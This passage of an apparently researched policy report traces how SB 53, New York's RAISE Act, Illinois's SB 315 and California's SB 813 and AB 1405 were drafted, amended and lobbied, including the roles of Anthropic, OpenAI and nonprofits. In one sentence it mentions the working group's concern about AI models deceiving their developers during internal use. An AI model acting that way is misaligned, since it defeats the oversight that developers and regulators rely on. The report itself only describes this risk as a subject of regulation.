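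The committee added the audits after Wiener and the sponsors announced the expanded bill in July, and Wiener gave them up within two months. They may have mattered less to him than the rest of the bill, or he may have expected to trade them away.

The evidence that the coalition influenced the definitions is stronger. In July it suggested that the bill exclude blackmail, theft by deception, publicly available data, minor contributions to harm, cyber threats, and something that appears to mean federal operations. The September text excludes lawful federal activity, publicly available information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It still covers extortion and theft by false pretence, but now covers fewer cyberattacks. Several matches with one short list are more convincing than a single match, although SB 1047 had already exempted public information and Anthropic had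 asked in 2024 for an exemption for American military and intelligence work.

The coalition's letter objected to the word "employee" because of possible confusion over who counts as one, and proposed protecting employees and contractors together as "covered persons". Wiener's final text gives contractors no protection. The letter therefore does not fully explain this cut, which more closely matches Anthropic's 2024 request to remove contractors from SB 1047's whistleblower rules.

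Raising the revenue threshold was not much of a concession to the trade associations either, since they did not want the bill to use revenue at all. In September they quoted the working group's warning about company size and argued that the bill ignored dangerous models from small developers. Their alternative could have brought many more companies under the law, which would probably have made the bill harder to pass. They also asked for 60 days to correct violations but did not get it, and they still called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error.

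Some groups still opposed the bill after the cuts. In July the committee's register listed two groups against it and four that opposed it unless Wiener amended it. In September the register listed five groups against it and four opposed unless amended, though some of those positions may have been out of date.

### OpenAI, Meta and the governor's office

OpenAI wanted California to defer to other governments' rules. On 11 August, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking him to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Lehane did not name SB 53, and the only specific cut he requested was the exemption for smaller developers. The next day OpenAI (2025)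 presented the letter as a warning against a "patchwork of state rules".

OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for. The September text lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of SB 53's own requirements, if the federal rules are at least as strict. This does not extend to the European code or to voluntary agreements. The July analysis doesn't mention this power, so the timing is consistent with OpenAI having influenced the change, but the request is a common one and others may have made it too.

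After the signing, a Meta spokesperson called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. OpenAI's position has moved further since then. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the company's new request in August 2026, in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

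Newsom's office worked on the text of SB 53 before the bill reached him, which it had not done with SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". Encode's Sneha Revanur also said her group had worked with Newsom. Neither identified a clause he had changed.

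Two of the changes could reflect the governor's preferences. Under the July version of the bill, the Attorney General, who is elected separately from the governor, would have received incident reports and updated the definition of a large developer. The September version gave both jobs to agencies under the governor, with less power over the definition. Other possible reasons are that the trade associations had objected to the Attorney General's power over the definition, and that committee staff had doubted his office could respond quickly to an emergency.

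### Anthropic's endorsement, the votes and the signature

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the final amendments. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. It was not a registered supporter in July, when the bill still included audits and larger penalties.

Nothing public shows that Wiener made a particular cut to win Anthropic's support, though the timing is consistent with the company having waited for concessions. In some respects Anthropic wanted a stricter law. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reported that the company saw gaps in the computing threshold and wanted more detailed testing requirements, so it is unlikely that Anthropic asked for every reduction in the bill's detail.

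Anthropic argued in its letter to the committee that without the law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It also contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Anthropic already did most of what the bill required, so it gave up little by endorsing it. The endorsement still helped Wiener, who could now show Newsom that a frontier developer wanted the bill signed.

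| Date in 2025 | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Full Senate, on the spring version | 37–0 |
| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12–0 |
| 16 July | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 10–0 |
| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–1 |
| 11 September | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 12–1 |
| 12 September | Full Assembly | 59–7 |
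| 13 September | Full Senate, to accept the Assembly's changes | 29–8 |

LegiScan's history of the bill gives the 16 July vote as 9–0, while its list of roll calls gives 10–0.

SB 53 won eleven more votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 had. The Senate vote was almost the same as the earlier bill's 30–9, even though SB 53 required much less of developers. The concessions and Anthropic's endorsement may have mattered more to Newsom and the Assembly than to senators.

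Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The bill no longer required outside audits, and the working group's three leaders were careful to say in a joint statement that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

### Did SB 53 follow Anthropic's 2024 proposal?

SB 53 looks like Anthropic's July 2024 proposal of published safety frameworks, enforced honesty and shared liability, but without the liability.

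The comparison is fairly accurate for the frameworks, because both let the company set its own safety standard. SB 53 is a little more demanding because it lists ten subjects that a framework must address, from cybersecurity to the risks of using a model inside the company.

Under SB 53, the state can penalise a large developer for failing to publish its framework, failing to follow it or making misleading statements about it. Anthropic had similarly wanted the state to act against companies that misrepresented whether they followed their frameworks. In practice, that is close to requiring companies to follow what they publish. SB 53 and Anthropic's proposals differ completely on liability. Wiener's office stressed that the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

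Anthropic's smaller requests provide a more precise test. The legislature refused five of them when it passed SB 1047, and SB 53 largely matches four of those:

| Request refused in 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Drop checks on cloud customers | No such checks |
| Exclude American military and intelligence operations | Excludes all lawful activity of the federal government |
| Remove the catch-all category of grave harms | Uses a closed list |
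| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the framework | Also protects reports of serious danger |

Anthropic got much of what it had wanted, and it helped shape the bill in some way. Its policy chief, Jack Clark, told KQED that the company had worked with Wiener to "develop practical safeguards". But its 2024 letter was probably not the template. SB 1047 would already have required developers to publish safety frameworks, and many did so voluntarily. Wiener could have dropped the cloud checks and the catch-all simply because he wanted a shorter bill with fewer opponents.

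Wiener left out liability, which Anthropic had offered to accept, and this is the main evidence against the idea that he copied Anthropic. Anthropic may have changed its mind by 2025, but a simpler explanation is that Wiener wanted to avoid a second veto. That may also explain why the July text had no general duty of care.

The working group's report is a better explanation for other features of SB 53. The bill includes a channel for the public to report incidents, which SB 1047 lacked and the group recommended. The group also discussed models that deceive their developers during internal use, a risk that SB 53 covers. The report does not account for the revenue threshold, which went against the group's advice, or for the removal of SB 1047's audit requirement.

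The sponsors' preferences explain the least. They liked the idea of turning voluntary commitments into law, but a year earlier they had campaigned for a bill with audits, a duty of care and liability, so they were probably settling for what they could get.

Most likely, the risk of another veto limited what Wiener could put in the bill, and the working group gave him a list of measures that Newsom would find hard to reject. The companies and trade associations then shaped the details. Anthropic was in a stronger position than the others because it could offer public support. Drafts exchanged between Wiener, the companies and the governor's office in August 2025 could show whether Anthropic had a larger role.

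### What the sponsors gained and gave up

Through SB 53, Encode and the Secure AI Project secured a lasting public record of how the largest developers manage catastrophic risk. A company that materially weakens its safety framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. Before SB 53, it could have made the change without telling the public. The European Union requires companies to disclose their safety plans only to a government agency, according to Wiener's office. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project had said in July that the bill was meant to provide "visibility" into developers' practices, and the sponsors largely achieved that.

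SB 53 leaves out most of SB 1047's power to act on what developers disclose. SB 1047 would have let a court judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, whereas a developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a poor plan and following it. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. Publicity, whistleblowers and the possibility of stricter laws later may be stronger incentives than the fine.

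The sponsors lost less compared with their own July text. The most damaging changes were probably that contractors lost protection, the definition of an incident became narrower, and reports on internal use became confidential instead of public. No public account shows whether all three sponsors agreed to these changes or whether any objected.

Economic Security California Action kept CalCompute, the provision it cared about most. It was in every version of SB 53 from the spring onwards, and no opponent criticised it in the letters that staff quoted. In the group's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), its director, Teri Olle, said CalCompute "will democratize access" to AI infrastructure. This was premature, because the law only creates a 14-member consortium to plan the computing cluster and report by January 2027, with seats for universities,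 labour organisations, public interest groups and technical experts. Even the consortium depends on the legislature providing money, which may be why nobody fought very hard to remove the provision.

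## Later state laws in New York, Illinois and California

After SB 53, other states could work from a text that a governor had signed and a frontier developer had endorsed. In New York, Governor Hochul cut the RAISE Act back to a version close to SB 53. Illinois copied much of SB 53 and added the independent audits that California had dropped. California then passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire them.

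### The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed

Assembly member Alex Bores, who has a background in computer science, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* described it as a revival of some of SB 1047's ideas. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 supports that description, since it used SB 1047's term "critical harm" and, like SB 1047, banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. SB 1047's sponsors therefore had some influence on the New York bill, even if none of them worked on it.

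It is unclear whether any nonprofits or academics helped to write New York's RAISE Act. The state does not list outside sponsors of bills, and no reliable account seems to name anyone outside the legislature who helped to write this one. Encode campaigned for the bill and says it helped to pass it. Bores explained the bill in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where he stressed safety protocols, third-party audits and whistleblower protection.

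When the bill passed, Encode's Adam Billen told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the bill would prevent a repeat of policymakers' failure to regulate social media. The AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM and Meta launched, replied that developers could not foresee every harmful use of their products. It predicted that companies would withhold advanced models from New York instead of making them safer.

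### What Hochul's amendments replaced

New York's governor, unlike California's, can agree on changes with legislators, sign a bill as passed, and have the legislature enact the changes early the next year. Hochul first proposed replacing the bill's entire text with language nearly identical to SB 53. She signed the bill in December 2025 after months of negotiation, and the agreed changes followed in a second bill, S.8828.

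| Subject | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing for training | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | As in SB 53 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
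| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Independent audit | Probably required | None | Probably none |
| New state office | None | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Sources disagree about whether New York's law requires audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the legislature passed an audit requirement that was then dropped in negotiations. Californian committee staff also described such a requirement in July 2025. But Springfield Business Journal reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under the law. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) finds no equivalent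 of Illinois's annual audit in either New York or California. The law firm is the better guide to the final text because clients rely on it to know what they must do.

The most important provision removed from the bill was the ban on releasing dangerous models. Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) had described the ban as one of the bill's two main parts a month before the signing. Without it, the law does not let the state judge whether a model is safe enough to release. The final law kept a faster reporting deadline than California's and higher fines for repeat violations, and it added a state office to oversee developers. The Carnegie Endowment still saw the result mainly as harmonisation, since New York had adopted the "trust but verify" approach of California's SB 53 instead of adding to a patchwork of state rules.

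### Who persuaded the governor?

The bill's sponsors blamed the companies, and their press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), celebrated a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". The NYU center also attributes the loss of the audits to heavy industry influence. The evidence for any one company's influence is weak, because neither source connects a company to a particular clause and the talks left no public record like California's committee analyses. Legislators who accept a weaker bill also have a reason to describe the opposition as overwhelming.

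SB 53 probably mattered as much as the lobbying did, because companies that disliked the RAISE Act could point to it instead of drafting an alternative. Many of the concessions Senator Wiener had made in Sacramento carried over to New York without the companies having to win each one again. Bores, by then running for Congress and facing campaign spending by AI industry donors, could either take the deal or risk a veto.

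### How Illinois got its audits

Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The act also adds stronger rules on whistleblower reporting inside companies and bars local governments from regulating AI. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that Illinois went furthest by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

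The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), written for a Californian hearing, describes how the Illinois audits work:

1. The developer gives the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit.
2. The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material departures, and assesses its internal controls.
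3. The report lists the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and their methods, and the lead auditor signs it.
4. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the report, and the developer publishes a summary.

No reliable public account identifies who put this clause into SB 315. Encode says it helped to pass the law, but that doesn't show that it wrote the clause. The Illinois auditor must examine the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance by the developer, its employees and its contractors. The final text of SB 1047 used the same phrase about auditors in 2024 and also required the lead auditor's signature. This unusual match is good evidence that the clause came from SB 1047, perhaps through a later bill that had borrowed from it. Illinois may therefore have adopted a provision that the Californian sponsors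 had twice failed to secure in their own state, even if someone else brought the text to Illinois.

The trade associations still opposed the bill. Ninia Linero of TechNet told an Illinois committee on 20 May that it would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Springfield Business Journal. That is a fair objection to an audit of whether a model is safe, but it is weaker against the Illinois audit, which mostly checks whether a company complied with the law and its own safety framework.

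That narrow scope also limits the protection, because a developer with a poor framework could still pass, as under SB 53. Audits begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of revenue, so the auditor's published summary may worry a developer more than the fine.

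### OpenAI, Anthropic and the rival bill

In April 2026 OpenAI backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage of at least $1 billion. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that, to qualify, a developer had to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore have escaped liability for a catastrophe if it had published its reports.

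OpenAI and Anthropic then supported SB 315 while it was still in the legislature. The NYU center says the bill faced fierce lobbying, but not from those two companies. According to the blog anintent, Anthropic claims it was the first AI lab to support the bill. At the signing, Anthropic told StateScoop that Illinois was the first state to combine transparency with "independent verification". OpenAI's Lehane (2026) later praised all three states' laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

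OpenAI's support for both Illinois bills is consistent. An audit costs a large developer a predictable amount, whereas a lawsuit after a catastrophe could ruin it. SB 315 did not expose OpenAI to any new liability of that kind. The company may also have expected Illinois to pass some law and preferred one based on rules it already followed elsewhere.

Anthropic's position changed more. In 2024 it wrote that some form of outside testing would eventually become a legal requirement but that nobody yet knew what the standards should be, and it worried about the audits in SB 1047. The Californian committee's staff quote a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei called for rules much stricter than SB 315's. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wanted the government to be able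 to block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

Anthropic's accompanying proposal would require evaluators to publish their own view of a developer's risk report, including any disagreement with its conclusions. The Illinois law, the strictest of the state laws, does not require this of auditors. Anthropic, which the law regulates, was therefore publicly proposing a stricter audit requirement than the law contains, which is a reason to doubt that its support for the bill depended on weakening the clause.

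### Fathom's first version of SB 813

By July 2026, California had considered audit requirements in several AI bills but had not enacted any of those requirements. Committee staff listed four bills from 2025 whose audit requirements were removed: SB 53, one on AI in health care, and two on chatbots.

Fathom, a nonprofit, instead wanted to reward companies that chose to have an outside check. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, helped come up with the idea and later became a policy fellow at Fathom. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the proposal as SB 813 in February 2025, with Fathom as the sponsor.

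The first version relied on private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations". Each would write its own plan for checking AI systems, and the Attorney General would approve the organisation for three years but could not change its plan. Developers of a model or application certified by one of these organisations would have a complete defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. Companies that used the certified product would have the same protection.

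Senate Judiciary Committee staff criticized this bargain in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In their example, a company notices serious faults in certified software for self-driving cars but sends the cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. A company would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them could make the harm look intentional. Staff also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards.

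Fathom had a conflict of interest too, because the bill it sponsored could have given it official authority and income from fees. It told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to become certifiers and that it was one of them. Fathom says it is a charity funded by philanthropists and takes no money from corporations, which answers the suspicion that it was acting for the AI companies but does not remove this conflict.

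### How the legal protection disappeared

| Version | Who oversees the checkers | What certification or an audit does in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Defeats most claims for injury or property damage |
| May 2025 | Attorney General, with new rules on plans and conflicts of interest | Creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which evidence can overturn |
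| January 2026 | A new state commission | No protection listed |
| 1 July 2026, with committee amendments | A state agency and commission | Is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case |
| September 2026, as signed | Government Operations Agency | Can help to reduce liability |

McNerney agreed to the first of these cuts in response to concerns in the Senate analysis, so staff and the bill's opponents both contributed to it. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill after those changes. The legislature took the bill no further that year, and The Dispatch reports that the appropriations committee held it.

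Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios in October 2025 that the bill would return with a different type of legal protection, after input from various groups. The January 2026 version, summarised in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), lists no legal protection. The state senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

The clause the Assembly committee added in July gave companies very little. In 2025 the Consumer Attorneys of California had argued that a company could already tell a court it had met a respected standard, and that courts could decide how much weight to give this. The 2026 wording is nearly the same as that position, so on the bill's most contested point the text ended up much closer to the opponents' view than to Fathom's original offer.

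### Why nonprofits disagreed about SB 813

Consumer and child-safety groups were the bill's strongest nonprofit critics in 2025. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity wrote that a developer could recklessly cut corners and still escape liability. They gave the example of an armed drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. They also objected to letting private bodies do a regulator's job, and wanted the state to regulate AI like other products that can cause substantial harm. By January 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was also on the list of opponents, though the analysis does not include the group's reasons.

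None of the safety groups behind SB 1047 and SB 53 was among the bill's registered supporters in April 2025, when the list consisted of Fathom and 21 individuals. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig had backed the bill, so it had support from the scientists most closely associated with SB 1047 but not registered support from the nonprofits that had sponsored SB 1047.

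Some of SB 1047's opponents also joined the supporters. Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* names Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, an early critic of the bill. A voluntary scheme appealed to people who distrusted state regulators, but others considered it dangerous because they thought companies would use it to avoid lawsuits.

Encode and the Secure AI Project registered as "support if amended" in July 2026. Encode said it was concerned about who would control the proposed seven-member commission, because the governor would have appointed five members. It asked that the legislature appoint a meaningful share of the members, and McNerney gave the Assembly speaker and the Senate Rules Committee one seat each. The analysis attributes this change to Encode by name, which is stronger evidence of a nonprofit's influence on a clause than anything in the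 public record of SB 1047.

The signed law seems to have dropped the commission, and Encode's seats with it. Its title, in the copy on GovBuddy, refers to independent verification organisations and no longer mentions a commission. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes a voluntary framework under the Government Operations Agency, with working groups to consult outsiders. This is closer to what CalChamber wanted, since it had argued that seven people could not know enough to set standards for every industry. Committee staff had suggested working groups as one answer to that concern.

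The Alliance for Secure AI, one of the nonprofits that supported the July version, wrote that nobody had settled who was qualified to test advanced AI, and that a standing body could update its standards faster than legislators could rewrite a statute. Encode's and Fathom's bills might therefore work together, with one state requiring audits and another deciding who is competent to do them.

### Did industry want auditors or no audits?

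AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, created the register of auditors that SB 813 needed. CalChamber, TechNet and two other associations opposed it in 2025, writing that auditors needed professional certification, clear standards and a duty of confidentiality, and that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent". Committee staff concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a system for overseeing auditors, not a lack of interest in auditing.

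That reading is too generous to the associations. SB 813 would have supplied some of the missing standards, yet TechNet opposed it and CalChamber opposed it unless amended. TechNet also argued that AI needs international standards and that California's would clash with those of Ohio and Connecticut, which were pursuing similar schemes. But an association that opposes audits until standards exist, and then opposes the body that would write them, can postpone audits indefinitely.

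The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and Newsom signed both bills on 9 September. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that from 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering. Auditors must keep their records for ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company within the past year. An auditor can seek a higher, optional status as an independent verification organisation.

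Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Nine days after signing them, Newsom ordered agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and asked experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. His order also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies, which would go well beyond what Fathom proposed.

### When the companies came on board

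On the day Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for both bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The Assembly had voted on SB 813 ten days earlier, so this endorsement could not have won a change to its text. Anthropic had similarly waited for the final amendments to SB 53 before endorsing it. A company can influence a bill by withholding its support, but a late endorsement is not evidence that it did.

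Illinois is the exception, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 before the final votes. TechNet was still attacking the bill's audits at the time, so the two companies can't have thought the audits had been removed. They may have helped settle the details, though the public record doesn't show it. Most of the bill was by then familiar from California and New York, which made early support easier than it would have been for SB 1047.

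Wiener, Bores and Didech, who wrote the three frontier safety laws, now work together openly. In Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), they asked the leading companies to slow development of more powerful models until safety research catches up.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | Wiener, with Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project | Bores and Gounardes; any outside drafters unknown | Edly-Allen and Didech; any outside drafters unknown | Fathom, with McNerney (SB 813); Bauer-Kahan (AB 1405) |
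| Early supporters | The three sponsors | Encode, Bengio and Hinton by the time it passed | Not established | Fathom and 21 individuals (SB 813) |
| Supporters by signature | The sponsors, other nonprofits and Anthropic | Encode | Encode, other safety groups, Anthropic and OpenAI | Fathom, other nonprofits and OpenAI |
| Lost on the way | Audits, larger fines and protection for contractors | Ban on releasing dangerous models, larger fines and probably audits | Not established | Near-immunity for certified products (SB 813) |
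| Added on the way | Safety frameworks and incident reports, after a spring version without them | A state oversight office | Not established; goes beyond SB 53 with annual audits | State oversight in place of certifiers' own plans (SB 813) |
| Frontier developers' support | Anthropic, after the final amendments | OpenAI praised the law after it was signed | Anthropic and OpenAI, before the final votes | OpenAI, on the day of signing |

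## What lobbying, campaign and grant records show

The legislators behind New York's RAISE Act said they had won despite millions of dollars in lobbying by technology companies. Public records make it possible to partly check claims like this. Lobbying reports show who paid to influence officials and on which bills. Campaign accounts show who paid for election advertising, and tax returns and grant lists show some of the nonprofits' funding.

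### What California's filings contain

The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) sets out California's lobbying disclosure rules. Lobbying firms and the organisations that employ lobbyists report every quarter. Other groups report only for quarters in which they spend at least $5,000 to influence state government. Each report lists the bills the filer "actively lobbied", which means somebody contacted officials on its behalf to influence them. Filers leave out bills they only monitored.

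California lobbying reports list payments separately from bills. California Government Code § 86116 requires an employer to report the total it paid to each lobbying firm. In the manual's sample form, an invented firm receives $9,000 from a client with three bills and $10,000 from a client with two. Both clients lobbied on AB 268, so together they could have spent anywhere from almost nothing to almost $19,000 on it. Spending on a particular bill can be identified only when the filer worked on no other bill. The form also has no space to say what change a client wanted.

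California does not require filers to disclose which offices or staff lobbyists met, or which lobbyist worked on which bill, according to CalMatters (2025). Reports are due a month after each quarter ends, so filers had until 31 October 2024 to report their lobbying for July to September. That quarter included Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, the August amendments, the final votes and Governor Newsom's veto, so nobody could use the reports to check who was lobbying before the bill was decided.

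The California Target Book, a political reference service, warns that lobbying filings give a bill's number but not its legislative session. A search for "SB 53" can therefore find lobbying on an unrelated bill from an earlier session.

The reports also leave out much of what a campaign does. In one of the manual's examples, a firm receives $50,000 from a client but reports only $15,000, because the rest paid for lobbying Congress and for a court case. A nonprofit's research or a professor's newspaper article would normally not be reported either, although both mattered in the fight over SB 1047.

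### New York and federal reports

New York's lobbyists file reports every two months that identify the bills they lobbied on and the officials or bodies they approached. The reports on the RAISE Act for June to December 2025 should therefore show who lobbied the governor's office while the governor negotiated the final text, but not what changes they asked for.

Federal lobbyists file quarterly reports that name the bills they lobbied on but do not break down their totals by bill. Journalists build searchable pages from these filings, such as ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's federal registration dates from 11 September 2023, two days before Senator Wiener announced the outline of SB 1047, so the group was preparing to lobby in Washington before it sponsored the California bill.

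### What the companies and nonprofits spent

The table shows reported spending to influence California's state government. Most figures come from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) and its analysis of the previous year. Meta's 2024 figure comes from LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials*.

| Organisation | 2024 (SB 1047) | 2025 (SB 53) |
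|---|---|---|
| Google | More than $10 million | More than $3.5 million |
| Meta | Nearly $366,000 from July to September | At least $4.6 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 | More than $155,000 |
| Anthropic | None reported | More than $200,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Less than in 2025 | $300,000 |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Nearly $7.4 million, including $7 million from Google | Not given |
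| TechEquity, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation | Not given | Nearly $200,000 |
| Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project | Not given | Not given |

CalMatters gives no totals for the four nonprofits that sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53, so comparing the two sides fairly would require adding up each group's quarterly reports. These totals also cover every subject on which an organisation lobbied the state.

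Anthropic reported no lobbying expenses in California in 2024, but the legislature wholly or partly adopted 12 of the company's 17 requests on SB 1047 that year. Google reported more than $10 million, yet nobody seems to have traced a clause of the bill to Google. A detailed letter from a company whose support the bill's author wants can evidently achieve more than a large lobbying budget.

Trade associations make companies' lobbying totals harder to interpret. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each either lobbied against SB 1047 directly or belonged to a group that did. Membership alone does not prove that a company agrees with a group, but companies can deliberately use such groups to influence bills. The Markup (2025) reported that Google took no public position on AB 566, a California privacy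 bill, while paying the California Chamber of Commerce and another group to influence it.

The same pattern appeared in 2026. San Jose Inside's *Big Tech Spending Big to Battle Data Center Backlash* found no filings that showed Google, OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft lobbying Californian lawmakers directly on data centres that session. Business groups that represent large technology companies lobbied instead. One of them, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, had spent over $100,000 lobbying on bills that included the data centre measures.

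The federal totals are larger but even less specific. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The watchdog Issue One counted $20 million in federal lobbying spending by eleven technology and AI companies in the first quarter of 2026, in figures published by the advocacy group Tech Oversight. Neither total shows how much of the money went to lobbying on catastrophic risk or on the proposals to override state AI laws.

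### How one ratio changes

Comparisons that include Google's spending can easily mislead. CalMatters said the company spent $10 million to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism, which could give the impression that much of the money went on SB 1047. According to LAist's more detailed account, Google spent $10.7 million from July to September 2024, including $7 million paid to the Computer & Communications Industry Association and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association, which ran advertisements against two journalism bills.

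TechEquity's $200,000 is the only nonprofit total in CalMatters' analysis, so it can serve as a rough yardstick:

1. If all of Google's spending counts, the ratio is $10.7 million to $200,000, or about 54 to 1.
2. Without the $9.75 million that Google paid to the two associations, $950,000 remains, and the ratio falls to about 5 to 1.
3. Google listed more than 30 bills. An equal split of the $950,000 between 30 of them gives SB 1047 about $32,000, and TechEquity's total is then six times larger than Google's.

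None of these is the true ratio for SB 1047, because TechEquity did not sponsor the bill and its figure covers all of 2025. The second calculation is the most reasonable, since it removes only spending known to be for something else. The third is the least fair because it divides Google's money between bills but not TechEquity's. Wiener's account also suggests that Google spent fairly little on lobbying legislators over SB 1047. He told LAist that the company's effort was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online.

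Adding organisations' totals together can also count the same money twice. Google reports its $7 million payment to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and the association reports that money again when it spends it. CalMatters acknowledges that its statewide total of $540 million for 2024 includes such duplicates.

### Committees and super PACs

Meta spent much more on Californian elections than on lobbying the state. In July 2025, the month Wiener added safety rules to SB 53, the company moved $20 million into a new committee to support candidates who favour fewer AI regulations. Meta and Google also each gave $5 million to a committee called California Leads. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) reports that Meta has funded similar work in Texas.

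The largest national groups are super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates for Congress. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support light regulation. Its main donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS) describes its network, which has one arm for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit that can run ads about issues without naming its donors. The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million to federal regulators, so searching for a single committee can miss most of the money.

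Public First supports stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that the group's Public First Action arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's share would be about $40 million, roughly 200 times what it spent lobbying California in 2025.

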